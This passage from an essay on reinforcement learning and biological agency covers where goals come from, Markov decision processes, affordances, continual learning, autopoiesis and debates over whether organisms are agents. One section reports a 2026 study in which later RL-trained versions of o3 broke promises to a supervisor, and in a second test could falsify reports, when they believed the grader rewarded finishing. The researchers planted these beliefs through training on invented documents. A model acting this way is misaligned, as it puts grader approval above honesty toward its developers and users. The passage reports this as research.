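They also argue that evolution can't be the agent whose goals organisms carry out, because it has no purposes. This is right, and it means that the blackbird didn't borrow its hunger from anyone in the way that a Go program borrows its aim of winning from the engineer who wrote its reward function.

The regress shows that RL leaves something unexplained. But a goal may belong to an organism even if the organism can't explain where the goal came from. Someone who learned to love chess from her father loves it no less than someone who discovered it alone. If a goal with an outside cause could never be an organism's own, no organism would have goals of its own, because every organism owes its existence to something else.

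Suppose an engineer built a molecule-for-molecule copy of a blackbird. Its set points would come from the engineer's plan, but it would starve without food, like the original. Under the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, the copy's need for food is its own because its continued existence depends on meeting that need. But under Butlin's theory, the copy's behaviour has no function until it learns something for itself, because it has no history of learning or selection. Anyone who thinks the copy is hungry from its first moment has a reason to think that whether a goal is an organism's own depends on how the organism works now, not on how it came about.

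A program can calculate reward with Keramati and Gutkin's exact formula and still fail that test because, like the simulated blackbird, it doesn't need the "energy" it collects. A simulated animal and a real one can have the same reward function, so that function can't be what makes the real animal's hunger its own.

### The reward in training and the goal acquired

A learner can also acquire a goal that differs from the one its designer intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right instead. Running right had led to the coin during training, so the reward function selected for behaviour that fitted either goal. It did not determine which goal the program would follow when running right no longer led to the coin.

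*Reward Function Design*, a guide to how researchers specify rewards, notes that a learner that plans ahead generally judges its plans by a learned estimate of value rather than by the reward function itself. If the estimate is wrong in a new situation, the learner can competently pursue something that would earn no reward.

The acquired goal may even be the approval of whatever gives the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this goal in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 taken from different stages of an RL run without safety training. A grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, usually rewards what the developers want. When it does, a model whose goal is to do what the developers want will behave identically to one whose goal is a high score.

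To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents had to cover both preferences, because a model that learned only what graders reward might assume that OpenAI's leadership wanted the same thing. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task.

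| Stage of RL training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless questions about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

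The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The main result comes from a single RL run, and training on the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

The broken promises also don't show that approval was the late model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking whether it pursues approval as a final goal or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Their results do show that RL can make a model's honesty depend on its estimate of the grader's preferences, even though its developers didn't intend this.

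Natural selection favoured blackbirds that left more offspring, but that doesn't mean any blackbird has offspring as a goal. A bird that wants worms, warmth and a mate will leave offspring in the conditions its ancestors lived in. To find out what it wants, a biologist has to change those conditions and see what the bird still pursues.

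## What is lost when states and actions are fixed in advance?

A biologist can put a real blackbird in a situation nobody planned for, but the blackbird's Markov decision process (MDP) contains only what its modeller wrote down: two states, fresh and exhausted, and two actions, dig and fly. If the bird started stealing worms from a thrush, the modeller would have to write a new MDP, because learning can't add states or actions to the existing one.

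### What the Markov assumption buys

The Markov assumption, that the present state is enough to predict what follows, keeps the policy small. Suppose the bird had to base each choice on everything it had seen and done that morning. With two possible observations and two actions, each step can go four ways, so ten steps can produce 4¹⁰ histories, about a million, and a policy would need an entry for each. In the MDP, the policy needs only two entries, regardless of the number of steps.

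The assumption also lets a learner benefit from repetition. Temporal-difference learning improves its estimate of a state's value each time the learner returns to that state, but a complete history never recurs. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of its own readers, who can never return to the state they were in before reading the sentence that mentions them.

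A partially observable MDP relaxes the assumption by hiding the state. The learner can then work with a belief, which gives a probability to each hidden state. Suppose the bird is 80% sure that a patch is fresh, and that a dig turns up a worm 90% of the time in a fresh patch and 30% of the time in an exhausted one. It digs and finds nothing. If we ignore the chance that the dig itself exhausted the patch, Bayes' rule gives

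p(fresh | no worm) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

The belief summarizes the past well enough that the Markov property holds again, with beliefs in place of states. But planning becomes much harder. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) reviews the classic results. When the number of steps is limited, finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Without that limit, no algorithm can solve every case.

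A belief also requires a list of hidden states to assign probabilities to, which modellers often don't have. A neural network can instead learn its own summary of past observations, as the small networks trained on odours and water did in the dopamine dispute. The modeller then doesn't have to specify the network's states, but still decides what it can sense and do. Elelimy and colleagues drop the Markov assumption and define an environment by how it responds to whole histories, but they still begin with finite sets of actions and observations.

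### New uses for old things

The psychologist James Gibson used the term "affordances" for the actions that something makes possible for an animal. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody could list all the affordances of even one object. An engine block drives a car. It can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on one of its corners. The uses may not be infinite in number, but one can't deduce one from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so someone who described the block as a paperweight would have no reason to mention its corners. (They also hold that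 no computation could discover such uses, which is a much stronger claim.)

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. A planning program could find the answer if its programmers had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such corners breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. But then the programmers, not the robot, would have discovered the new use. Without these facts, the robot can only move about at random. It may bump into the block and sense that it is hard, or push it and find that it moves to the left, but it cannot tell which discovery will matter. Roli and colleagues conclude that the robot would need blind luck, because it has no sign that it is getting closer until the nut opens.

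How much luck it needs depends on that last point. Suppose the robot has to pick up the nut, carry it to the block and strike it on a corner, and that random movement achieves each step one time in a hundred. Doing all three in a row would take about a million attempts on average, but about 300 would be enough if something marked each step as progress. A curiosity reward for unfamiliar sensations might mark some of the steps, and once a nut has opened, value spreads back to the earlier ones.

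Animals have to search too. Roli and colleagues argue that crows and chimpanzees can improvise because things matter to organisms. That explains why a hungry crow cares about food, but not how it finds the right tool. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* starts from the same ability to imagine untried uses but draws the opposite conclusion, that such insights must be computable from an animal's or robot's memories of its actions and how they felt. A robot that had once cracked a nut on a stone might try the block because it feels like the stone.

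A defender of RL can add that the robot always had enough actions. If its arm has seven joints and each can take ten positions, it has ten million possible commands at every step. Every way of cracking a coconut is a sequence of these commands, so in that sense the new act was available from the start.

A fixed list of actions can include a movement but leaves out what it means to the organism. The same downward swing can open food, frighten a rival or be a stumble, and a list of joint positions doesn't distinguish them. *Naturalizing relevance realization* describes goals, actions and affordances as continually reshaping one another. Once an animal can open nuts, for instance, a hard stone becomes worth carrying and a palm tree worth visiting.

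A reinforcement learner has something like this on a small scale. After training, it assigns the swing a high value when a nut lies on the corner and a low value otherwise, so it distinguishes movements by what they lead to. But it measures all of them by the same reward. If the reward counts opened nuts, the learner can discover many ways to open nuts, but no reason to do anything else with the block. This part of the objection concerns fixed rewards, so it would remain even if the list of actions were endless.

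Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that an algorithm operates in a small world, where somebody has already defined everything, while an organism lives in a large one, where information is scarce and ambiguous and most problems are ill-defined. An example in *Emergence of Organisms* makes this contrast look less sharp. Robots sweep a floor that happens to have bumps near the charging sockets. One robot runs into something and gets a dent that fits the bumps, so it reaches the sockets sooner. Nobody had listed dents among its possibilities. If this robot were a reinforcement learner, the command "forward" would have a new effect near a bump, and the robot could learn to exploit that effect without any new action. In a simulated room, the same accident could happen only if a programmer had written rules for denting metal. A fixed list of commands therefore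 limits a learner much less in a real room than in a simulated one.

### Arranging the workspace

The dent was an accident, but people and animals also rearrange their surroundings to make later actions easier. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh called this spatial action and complained in 1995 that research on planning had overlooked it. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue that reward explains it poorly when the state is not Markov. In a Markov world, the learner already has all the information it needs, so it has no need to rearrange anything. In other worlds, an act such as writing a note changes what the learner will be able to perceive and do. The learner gets no reward when it writes the note, and the Bellman equation treats the note's later effects as noise.

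The obvious reply is that such acts pay off in later reward. Suppose a carpenter can spend the first hour of the day tidying the bench, at a cost of 5, or start work at once. An hour's work earns 3 at a tidy bench and 2 at an untidy one. With a discount rate of 0.9 an hour, and a day that for simplicity never ends, the totals are:

tidy first: −5 + 0.9 × 30 = 22

start at once: 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20

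Judged on reward alone, tidying is the better choice, provided the state records whether the bench is tidy. If the learner's representation leaves this out, it stores a single value V for being at the bench. A temporal-difference learner then compares −5 + 0.9V for tidying with 2 + 0.9V for starting at once. Starting at once looks better by 7, whatever V is, so the learner won't tidy. Harutyunyan and colleagues have this difficulty in mind.

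However, a learner that waited and added up all the rewards after each choice would find totals of 22 and 20, and would learn to tidy without ever perceiving that the bench was tidy. The problem comes from judging an act by the value of the next state, not from reward itself. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that a lucky learner might eventually learn this, but not robustly. They may well be right about long tasks, where many other things also affect the total. But the simulated learners that came to rely on their own fading trails were rewarded only for reaching the goal.

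Another reply is to take the effort of thinking into account. Even master Tetris players turn falling pieces on the screen more often than necessary, although they could turn them in their heads. If mental rotation is slow or tiring, the extra key presses may save time or effort. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that the player would have to perceive how much time and effort each option takes, and that deciding whether to save effort is another problem that takes effort, and so on without end. A habit would end this regress, because a player who has learned that turning pieces on the screen works well doesn't need to calculate before each turn.

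Their deeper claim is that an act can lead to reward without being driven by it. One could test this by looking for cases where people arrange their tools even though doing so cannot bring a reward. If carpenters arranged an unfamiliar set of tools just as carefully when they knew that someone would clear the bench a minute later, neither expected reward nor habit would explain it very well.

### Coherence and complex numbers

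Harutyunyan and colleagues call the missing principle coherence, a drive towards a good fit, or "resonant coupling", between an agent and its surroundings. Their main case is the extended mind. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. Later defenders no longer required the notebook to work like a memory, only that notebook and brain work well together. Harutyunyan and colleagues propose that coherence leads someone like Otto to bring a notebook into his thinking.

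They express the idea by changing the kind of number that a learner uses. Many learners calculate value by multiplying features, which describe the situation, by weights, which the learner has acquired. Harutyunyan and colleagues make both of them complex numbers, each with a size and an angle, called its phase. For a weight w and a feature φ, with phases θw and θφ, the product is

w\*φ = |w||φ| [cos(θφ − θw) + i sin(θφ − θw)]

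Here i is the square root of −1, and the star reverses the phase of w. With sizes of 2 and 3, the product depends on the phases as follows:

| Difference in phase | Real part | Imaginary part |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 0 |
| 60° | 3 | 5.2 |
| 90° | 0 | 6 |
| 180° | −6 | 0 |

The real part is the usual value, and the imaginary part represents the agent's confusion. Coherence means aligning the phases. If tidying the bench removes a phase difference of 60°, value rises from 3 to 6 immediately, before any reward, which is how the proposal credits tidying. Eliminating the imaginary part would not be enough, because it is also zero at 180°, where the fit is worst. Harutyunyan and colleagues reject that goal for a different reason, which is that an agent that only avoided confusion might sit in a dark room forever.

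The proposal has no algorithm and no experiments yet. It leaves open how a learner would get a phase for a bench or a notebook from ordinary observations. Complex numbers have no natural order, so "choose the action with the highest value" needs a new definition, and the Bellman equation needs reworking. Harutyunyan and colleagues also seem to have made a slip in one formula. They describe perfect coupling as a weight equal to the feature with its phase reversed, but in their product the phases line up when the weight and the feature are equal.

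It is also unclear whether coherence is a separate principle. The agent still tries to maximise the real part, so coherence affects its choices by increasing that quantity. Harutyunyan and colleagues answer that the increase comes from how the agent and its surroundings fit together, not from an outcome. The mathematics also does not settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that this question stops mattering because weights and features contribute interchangeably to the product. But two factors can do that without being parts of the same thing, as price and number of sales do when they are multiplied to give a shop's revenue.

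### Learning without a final answer

Organisms make lasting changes to their surroundings, as when spiders build webs and ants lay trails. Biologists call this niche construction, and it can make what an organism learned earlier untrue. Similarly, when the ride-hailing company Lyft's program matches a driver with a passenger, the match moves the driver and so changes the program's next matching problem.

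RL researchers usually treat learning as a search for a solution, which can stop once the solution is found. Abel and colleagues call this the second dogma of the field and propose treating learning as endless adaptation instead. Continual reinforcement learning studies problems that call for such adaptation. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. Checkers doesn't count, because a program that already plays perfectly has nothing left to learn.

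An agent may have to keep learning forever even in a world that never changes. The big world hypothesis of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton holds that an agent is often "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", too small even to represent the best policy. For example, the worms in a garden might always lie under leaves in the northern half and under open grass in the southern half. A bird that can store only one rule about where to look makes 100 searches in one half before moving to the other. If it always keeps the same rule, it looks in the right place half the time. If it keeps learning and needs ten wrong searches to switch rules, it is right 90% of the time. A bird with room for both rules, and for noticing which half it is in, could learn them once and stop.

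*Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the AI research institute MIRI, explains why an agent inside a world cannot hold an exact model of it. The model would have to include the whole agent, even though the model is only part of the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal learning problem in which the agent, however large, is always smaller than its world. The agent's goal is "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its experience. The paper concludes that any agent that stops learning falls short of this goal. But this conclusion depends on the goal, which favours learning new things. A bird in the same world that wanted only worms might learn a good enough rule for finding them and then stop learning.

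Most RL systems in use stop learning before release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that these systems should keep learning wherever a reward signal remains available. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and goes through a cycle of release and retraining about every two hours. With this method it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures don't separate the benefit of learning continually from the benefit of learning from users at all.

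"Never stops learning" is also hard to define. Abel, Precup and colleagues describe learning as switching among a set of basic behaviours, but many different sets will fit the same agent. Take a blackbird that has settled on digging in fresh patches and flying from exhausted ones. It counts as a continual learner if the basic behaviours are "always dig" and "always fly", because it switches between them forever, but it has stopped learning if its whole policy is one of the basic behaviours. "Adaptation" is also ambiguous. At a discussion of the three dogmas in March 2026, Abel offered four possible meanings: having a special learning mechanism, changing behaviour because of experience, becoming less uncertain, and getting better at a task. A bird that comes to fear a harmless scarecrow has changed its behaviour because of experience, but it hasn't got better at a task.

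### Change without a target

Hamidi and Deacon think evolution can supply the missing account of adaptation. They argue that evolution has a second process, in addition to selection for fitness, that produces variety without a goal. They use novelty search as a model of this process. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed this method, which keeps candidates because they differ from earlier ones, whether or not they are closer to a goal.

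Suppose the exit of a maze lies just behind a wall, and earlier robots have all stopped in front of that wall. One new robot also stops there, 0.2 metres from the nearest earlier stopping place. Another wanders into a side passage and stops 4 metres from the nearest earlier stopping place. A search that rewards closeness to the exit keeps the first robot and stays stuck. Novelty search keeps the second, whose descendants may find a way around the wall.

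Hamidi and Deacon describe three mechanisms that keep such a search open-ended. Candidates can escape competition by finding an unoccupied niche. Environments change along with the creatures in them. And a minimal criterion replaces the ranking of candidates, so any viable candidate may reproduce and gains no extra advantage by doing better. In a discussion summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light*, Abel asked where the viability threshold comes from. Hamidi conceded that his account leaves this to evolution, but replied that the three mechanisms at least clarify what evolution has to do.

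Novelty search has no fixed goal, but its designers decide in advance what counts as a difference. If they compare only where robots stop, a robot that hops to a familiar spot does not count as new. Roli and colleagues criticize Avida, a program in which digital organisms evolve, on similar grounds. Some of the organisms became parasites, which can surprise an observer, but they could feed only on things the programmers had made edible. In their view, the program only recombines what it already contains, whereas living organisms create possibilities that did not exist before.

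Yet organisms also gain a great deal from recombining existing parts. The human immune system shuffles a limited stock of DNA segments to make an enormous variety of antibodies, then multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to bind to an invader. Hamidi and Deacon note that the system can recognise substances that neither the individual nor any ancestor has met.

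## Does agency require a body that maintains itself?

An immune system that fails to recognise an invader may die along with the body it protects, and a blackbird killed by a cat cannot learn from the encounter. A reinforcement learner, however, gets a low reward when it fails and then starts again. Programs that learn video games often lose thousands of lives before they play well, and each lost life helps to correct their value estimates.

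An MDP can represent death as a state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no further reward. Suppose a blackbird receives a reward of 1 at every step in a safe garden. With γ at 0.9, staying there is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Another garden gives a reward of 2 per step, but after each step there is a 20% chance that a cat kills the bird. That garden is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 7.1, so the best policy is to stay in the safe one. If the modeller instead sets the reward for every step of life to −1 and leaves the reward for death at 0, staying in the safe garden is worth −10 and death is worth 0. The best policy by the learner's only standard, reward, is then to find the cat as quickly as possible.

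Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a living thing's standards arise from what it needs to survive. If so, those standards cannot easily conflict with its survival.

### How a cell makes itself

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, or self-making, for a system that continually produces and assembles its own physical parts. Jaeger illustrates the idea with a free-living cell such as a bacterium, in which three processes depend on one another:

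| Process | What it provides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis: metabolism builds proteins, fats and the units of DNA | Material for the membrane and the cell's molecular machinery | Enzymes that have folded into the right shape |
| Upkeep of the internal chemical conditions | The surroundings in which proteins fold and larger parts assemble | Controlled traffic through the membrane |
| Transport: proteins in the membrane let nutrients in and waste out | Steady internal conditions | A membrane and working transport proteins |

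If the transport proteins stop working, the chemistry inside the cell drifts. New proteins then fold badly, including replacements for the faulty transport proteins, and soon synthesis fails too.

Theorists describe this arrangement in terms of constraints, which channel a process without being used up by it. An engine's cylinder, for example, makes expanding gas push a piston, but the gas does not build the cylinder. In a cell, enzymes channel chemical reactions, and some of those reactions make enzymes. A system has organisational closure when each of its constraints depends on at least one other and helps to produce at least one other. Only the loop of constraints is closed, and matter and energy must keep flowing through the cell or it will run down.

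This makes the cell precarious, because it exists only as long as it keeps working. The philosopher Hans Jonas called its condition "needful freedom", because a cell isn't tied to any particular matter but always needs more of it.

### From existing to succeeding and failing

In their book *Biological Autonomy* (2015), the philosophers Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio derive norms from this organisation. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, discusses their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

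1. A bacterium exists only while its parts keep one another going.
2. Its activities help to keep them going.
3. Those activities happen only because the parts have kept going so far.
4. So the bacterium ought to do what its existence requires, and an activity that does not contribute to this has failed.

On this account, agency belongs to the constraints that regulate how the system interacts with its surroundings. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction, and its runs are longer when the concentration of food is rising. The food supports the synthesis that rebuilds the flagella it swims with.

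An *E. coli* mutant that can only tumble stays where it is and may starve. Microbiologists can also make a normal bacterium fail by attracting it with alpha-methylaspartate, a chemical that resembles a nutrient but that the bacterium cannot feed on. Its steering works normally, but the swim fails because reaching the chemical does nothing to keep the bacterium alive.

The last step is the weak one. A snowman will stop existing unless it stays cold, but a melting snowman hasn't failed at anything. Moreno and Mossio can answer that a snowman does nothing to stay cold, whereas a bacterium's existence depends on what it does. That is a real difference, but one can still doubt that it creates an "ought".

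Fulda adds two objections. First, survival rarely requires any particular action. If something blocked its path to the sugar, the bacterium would take another, so the path it actually took was appropriate but not necessary. Second, most failures don't kill. An animal that misses an insect or stays slightly too warm goes on living, so if existence were the only norm, the animal would still meet it perfectly.

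In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed the concept of adaptivity, the capacity to detect and correct a drift towards the limits of survival. This helps with the second objection, because missing the insect leaves the animal nearer to starvation, so it can do worse without dying.

Reproduction is harder to explain as self-maintenance. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in their one breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and bleeding guts, and soon die. Males that researchers keep away from females live longer. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne cite this case in *Biological agency* (2025), a critique of the idea that organisms are agents. If the norm is to maintain oneself, the male that mates has failed and the celibate male has succeeded, which is the reverse of what most biologists would say. Jaeger treats such sacrifices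 as exceptions that mostly benefit offspring or other relatives. This is sound biology, but it means an individual's norms cannot all come from maintaining itself.

### The case against machines

Jaeger sees three differences between organisms and algorithms: organisms make themselves, live in a large and ill-defined world, and do not separate software from hardware. Engineers separate the two in a computer so that one machine can run any program. In a cell, genes carry the code for the enzymes that read genes, as if a program made the processor that runs it. Those enzymes work only after folding in chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains.

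Jaeger grants that programs can imitate self-production. Some formal systems even let operations rewrite the program's own rules. But he thinks any such simulation must leave out some of what an organism can do, and he concludes that algorithms are tools that act only on behalf of real agents.

The differences in organisation still hold for 2026 systems. Language models don't build their own chips, and engineers can pause, copy and restore them. But Jaeger's claims about ability have not held up well. He held that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous or ill-defined situations and can affect the world only through people. AI agents now take loosely worded requests, work out what the person probably wants, choose intermediate goals and operate real computers for hours without help. He also held that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. OpenAI's training shaped the o3 versions that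 learned to side with their grader, but nobody at OpenAI chose that goal.

The claim that algorithms lack these abilities is no longer a prediction about what algorithms will do if its defenders would dismiss any performance as mere mimicry.

Jaeger also contrasts organisms with programs, which one can store and reload indefinitely. But microbiologists can store bacteria in a freezer for decades, and the bacteria resume growing when thawed. The contrast is better drawn when both are active, because a bacterium that stops taking in food eventually falls apart, while a program that stops earning reward keeps running.

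In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) base their argument on the history of organisms as well as their precariousness. An organism comes only from another organism, unlike a flame, which can appear wherever conditions are right. Organisms also depend on their particular materials, since a cell's functions are inseparable from its proteins and membranes, whereas a hammer can be made of steel or stone. And organisms must find food and avoid being eaten. Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency, and that any agency machines seem to have belongs to their makers.

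The argument from history implies that the first cells were not agents, because they cannot have come from earlier cells. If they were agents, agency can begin without a parent organism. The argument from materials is no stronger, because aeroplanes can fly even though every natural flyer has wings of living tissue.

Precariousness matters more, as does a question that Soto and Sonnenschein raise: who would judge whether an AI's action had succeeded, the AI or its creator? The Go program's designers defined success through its reward function, but a bacterium that starves has failed whether or not anyone judges it.

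### The candle flame and the autogen

A candle flame comes close to qualifying, because its activity keeps it going and it is precarious. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick, vaporises and burns, producing more heat. If you blow the flame out, it doesn't relight itself.

Hamidi and Deacon exclude the candle flame because it hastens its own end by using up the fuel it depends on as fast as it can. This reason alone isn't quite enough, since bacteria in a flask will also eat all the sugar and then starve. Closure gives a better reason. A flame doesn't rebuild the wick or the shape of the wax, which the candle-maker supplied, whereas a bacterium builds its own membrane and enzymes. A flame also can't change how it burns in order to last longer, while some bacteria turn into tough, dormant spores when food runs out.

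Deacon's autogen, which he and Hamidi use to end the regress over where rewards come from, is a hypothetical chemical system, simpler than a cell, that would cross the line between the two. It combines two processes that would each burn out alone:

1. Catalysts speed up one another's production. Left to itself, this reaction continues until the raw material runs out or the catalysts drift apart.
2. The reaction also produces molecules that stick together to form a container, much as proteins form the coat of a virus. Left to itself, this process stops when the loose molecules run out.
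3. Containers form most readily where catalysis is fastest, so they tend to enclose the catalysts.
4. A closed container keeps the catalysts together and cuts them off from fresh material, which halts the reaction before it has used everything up.
5. If something breaks the container, the catalysts meet fresh material, and the reaction produces more catalysts and a new container. If the pieces form two containers, the autogen has reproduced.

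Each process therefore limits the other and supplies what the other needs. The arrangement can persist even as all its molecules change. Hamidi and Deacon argue that such a unit makes its own boundary and can succeed or fail at persisting, so it has norms of its own.

They present the autogen as a model and do not report that anyone has made one in a laboratory. But they consider the theory testable, because a mechanism, unlike a lucky accident, can be reproduced. Chemists could look for suitable molecules, break the containers repeatedly and see whether intact ones kept reappearing.

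Even a working autogen might not be much of an agent. Once closed, it does nothing until something else damages it, and it cannot move towards raw material. It meets the criterion of individuality better than the criterion of being the source of its own activity. Soto and Sonnenschein would probably not count it as an agent, since they deny agency even to viruses, which cannot generate activity by themselves. Hamidi and Deacon claim only that a theory of agency needs a self-maintaining unit of this kind, and they accept that such a unit wouldn't be enough to explain human agency.

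In 2024, Miguel Aguilera and Xabier Barandiaran took a more mathematical approach with Thermina, a minimal model of an autonomous agent. It uses stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of energy and disorder in systems where random fluctuations matter. Hamidi and Deacon describe Thermina as having a self-maintaining state, recognisable by its continuing production of entropy. They object that the modellers supply a "charger" from outside and arrange the system so that the energy it dissipates does useful work. An autogen would have to produce the corresponding constraint itself.

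This objection comes from supporters of a rival theory, and the autogen also assumes some of what it needs. It starts with molecules that catalyse one another and happen to produce the material for a container. Thermina assumes the loop of constraints already exists and models its thermodynamics, while the autogen is meant to explain how such a loop could arise.

### Is biological agency a useful idea?

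DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that biology needs a concept of agency. They mainly oppose the claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. In their view, natural selection explains why organisms have goal-directed traits and mechanisms explain how those traits work, so there is nothing further for agency to explain. Saying that a wound heals because the organism pursues the goal of healing adds nothing to an account of clotting and cell growth, and it doesn't predict when healing will fail.

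They also argue that goals cannot be inferred from behaviour. Some theorists define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches from many starting points despite disturbances. Animals reach death in this way, so the definition would make death one of their goals, but nobody thinks it is.

DiFrisco and Gawne also consider *E. coli*'s switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose when glucose is scarce. Calling this switch a decision does not explain it, just as it would not explain why a heated fluid switches between patterns of flow. No experiment could test whether the organism as a whole, rather than its parts, causes its behaviour, because an experimenter cannot alter the whole without altering the parts.

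They suspect the idea survives because people see purpose too readily. For example, viewers of a 1944 animation by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel describe its moving triangles as chasing and helping one another.

Their objection to theories like Moreno and Mossio's is milder. They say these theories describe real processes in cells but could do so without the word "agency". If these critics are right, closure and precariousness are still sound biological concepts, and the only question is whether to call the result agency.

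In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball accuses them of a category error for treating agency as a rival explanation. He regards it as a phenomenon that mechanisms and evolution should explain. Similarly, photosynthesis is a name for what the absorption of light and the movement of electrons achieve together, not a rival to them. Evolution explains why hares run from foxes, but it cannot predict which way a particular hare will turn, because that depends on the ground, how tired the hare is and how close the fox has come. Ball suggests that a theory of agency would describe how organisms combine such information and settle conflicts between their aims.

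He also uses the animation to support his own view. The viewers were right to detect purpose, because Heider and Simmel had planned every movement, but they attributed it to the shapes instead of the filmmakers.

Ball's reply works against the view that a mechanism for agency would show agency to be unreal, but it is a weaker answer to the demand for a research programme. Biologists can measure photosynthesis by the oxygen it releases, but they have no agreed measure of agency. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay sympathetic to the idea, concedes that there is no proper theory yet. In it, Henry Potter, a researcher who wants to make agency a scientific concept, proposes starting with measurable indicators of its different dimensions. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, replies in the same essay that agency in her sense involves no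 conscious desire and that its presence in organisms is a testable hypothesis.

A more modest defence of talk about goals is that it would be useful to biologists even if it gave them no evidence about whether organisms really have goals. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they may also leave things out.

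### Goals without self-maintenance

Some philosophers keep the concept of agency without defining it by self-maintenance. Fulda contrasts constitutive accounts, which are based on a system's internal organisation, with dynamical accounts, which are based on its pattern of behaviour. For example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left. An amoeba hunting smaller prey shows a similar pattern, though it has no legs or brain.

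Fulda compares agency to viscosity. Honey, water and milk are made of different molecules, but physicists can describe how all three resist flowing without mentioning molecules. He proposes defining agency by patterns of behaviour and using closure to explain how living things produce those patterns. A self-maintaining body would then be one way of being an agent, and perhaps not the only one.

But behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a cheetah from a guided missile, which also turns when its target turns. Fulda excludes the missile because its goal comes from its designers. How the missile pursues its target doesn't reveal where its goal came from, so the definition still needs something besides behaviour.

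In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea place the source of goal-directedness entirely outside the organism. A dung beetle, for example, steers by polarised light to roll its ball of dung away from the heap in a straight line, so that other beetles cannot steal it. When researchers used shields to block beetles' view of the sky, the beetles could no longer get away from the heap. The beetle's brain provides the machinery for steering, but only the light carries information about direction.

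For Babcock and McShea, a system is goal-directed if a large structure surrounding it, which they call a field, guides it onto a course from different starting points and back to that course after disturbances. By this standard, even a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, because gravity guides it to the bottom.

They define agency separately, as control by fields inside the system. A swimmer who goes out to sea to escape noisy children is acting as an agent, because states of the swimmer's own brain direct the muscles. A swimmer carried out by a rip current, whatever they do, is not. Agency of this kind comes in degrees. A beetle has more than a bacterium, and even a hurricane has a little, because its rotation shapes its eye.

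Babcock and McShea illustrate their dispute with Moreno and Mossio with a bacterium that has no food gradient to follow and swims at random. They expect Moreno and Mossio to deny that this is agency, since it does nothing for the bacterium's upkeep. Babcock and McShea hold that the bacterium has more agency than when it had a gradient to follow, because nothing outside is directing it. They accept that it will starve, and say that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency.

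This seems to confuse information with control. A driver who can read the road signs has at least as much control of the car as one in thick fog. The beetle experiment shows that the beetle needs light to hold its course. It does not show that the beetle's goals come from outside, since beetles that are still making their balls are under the same sky and have no reason to leave.

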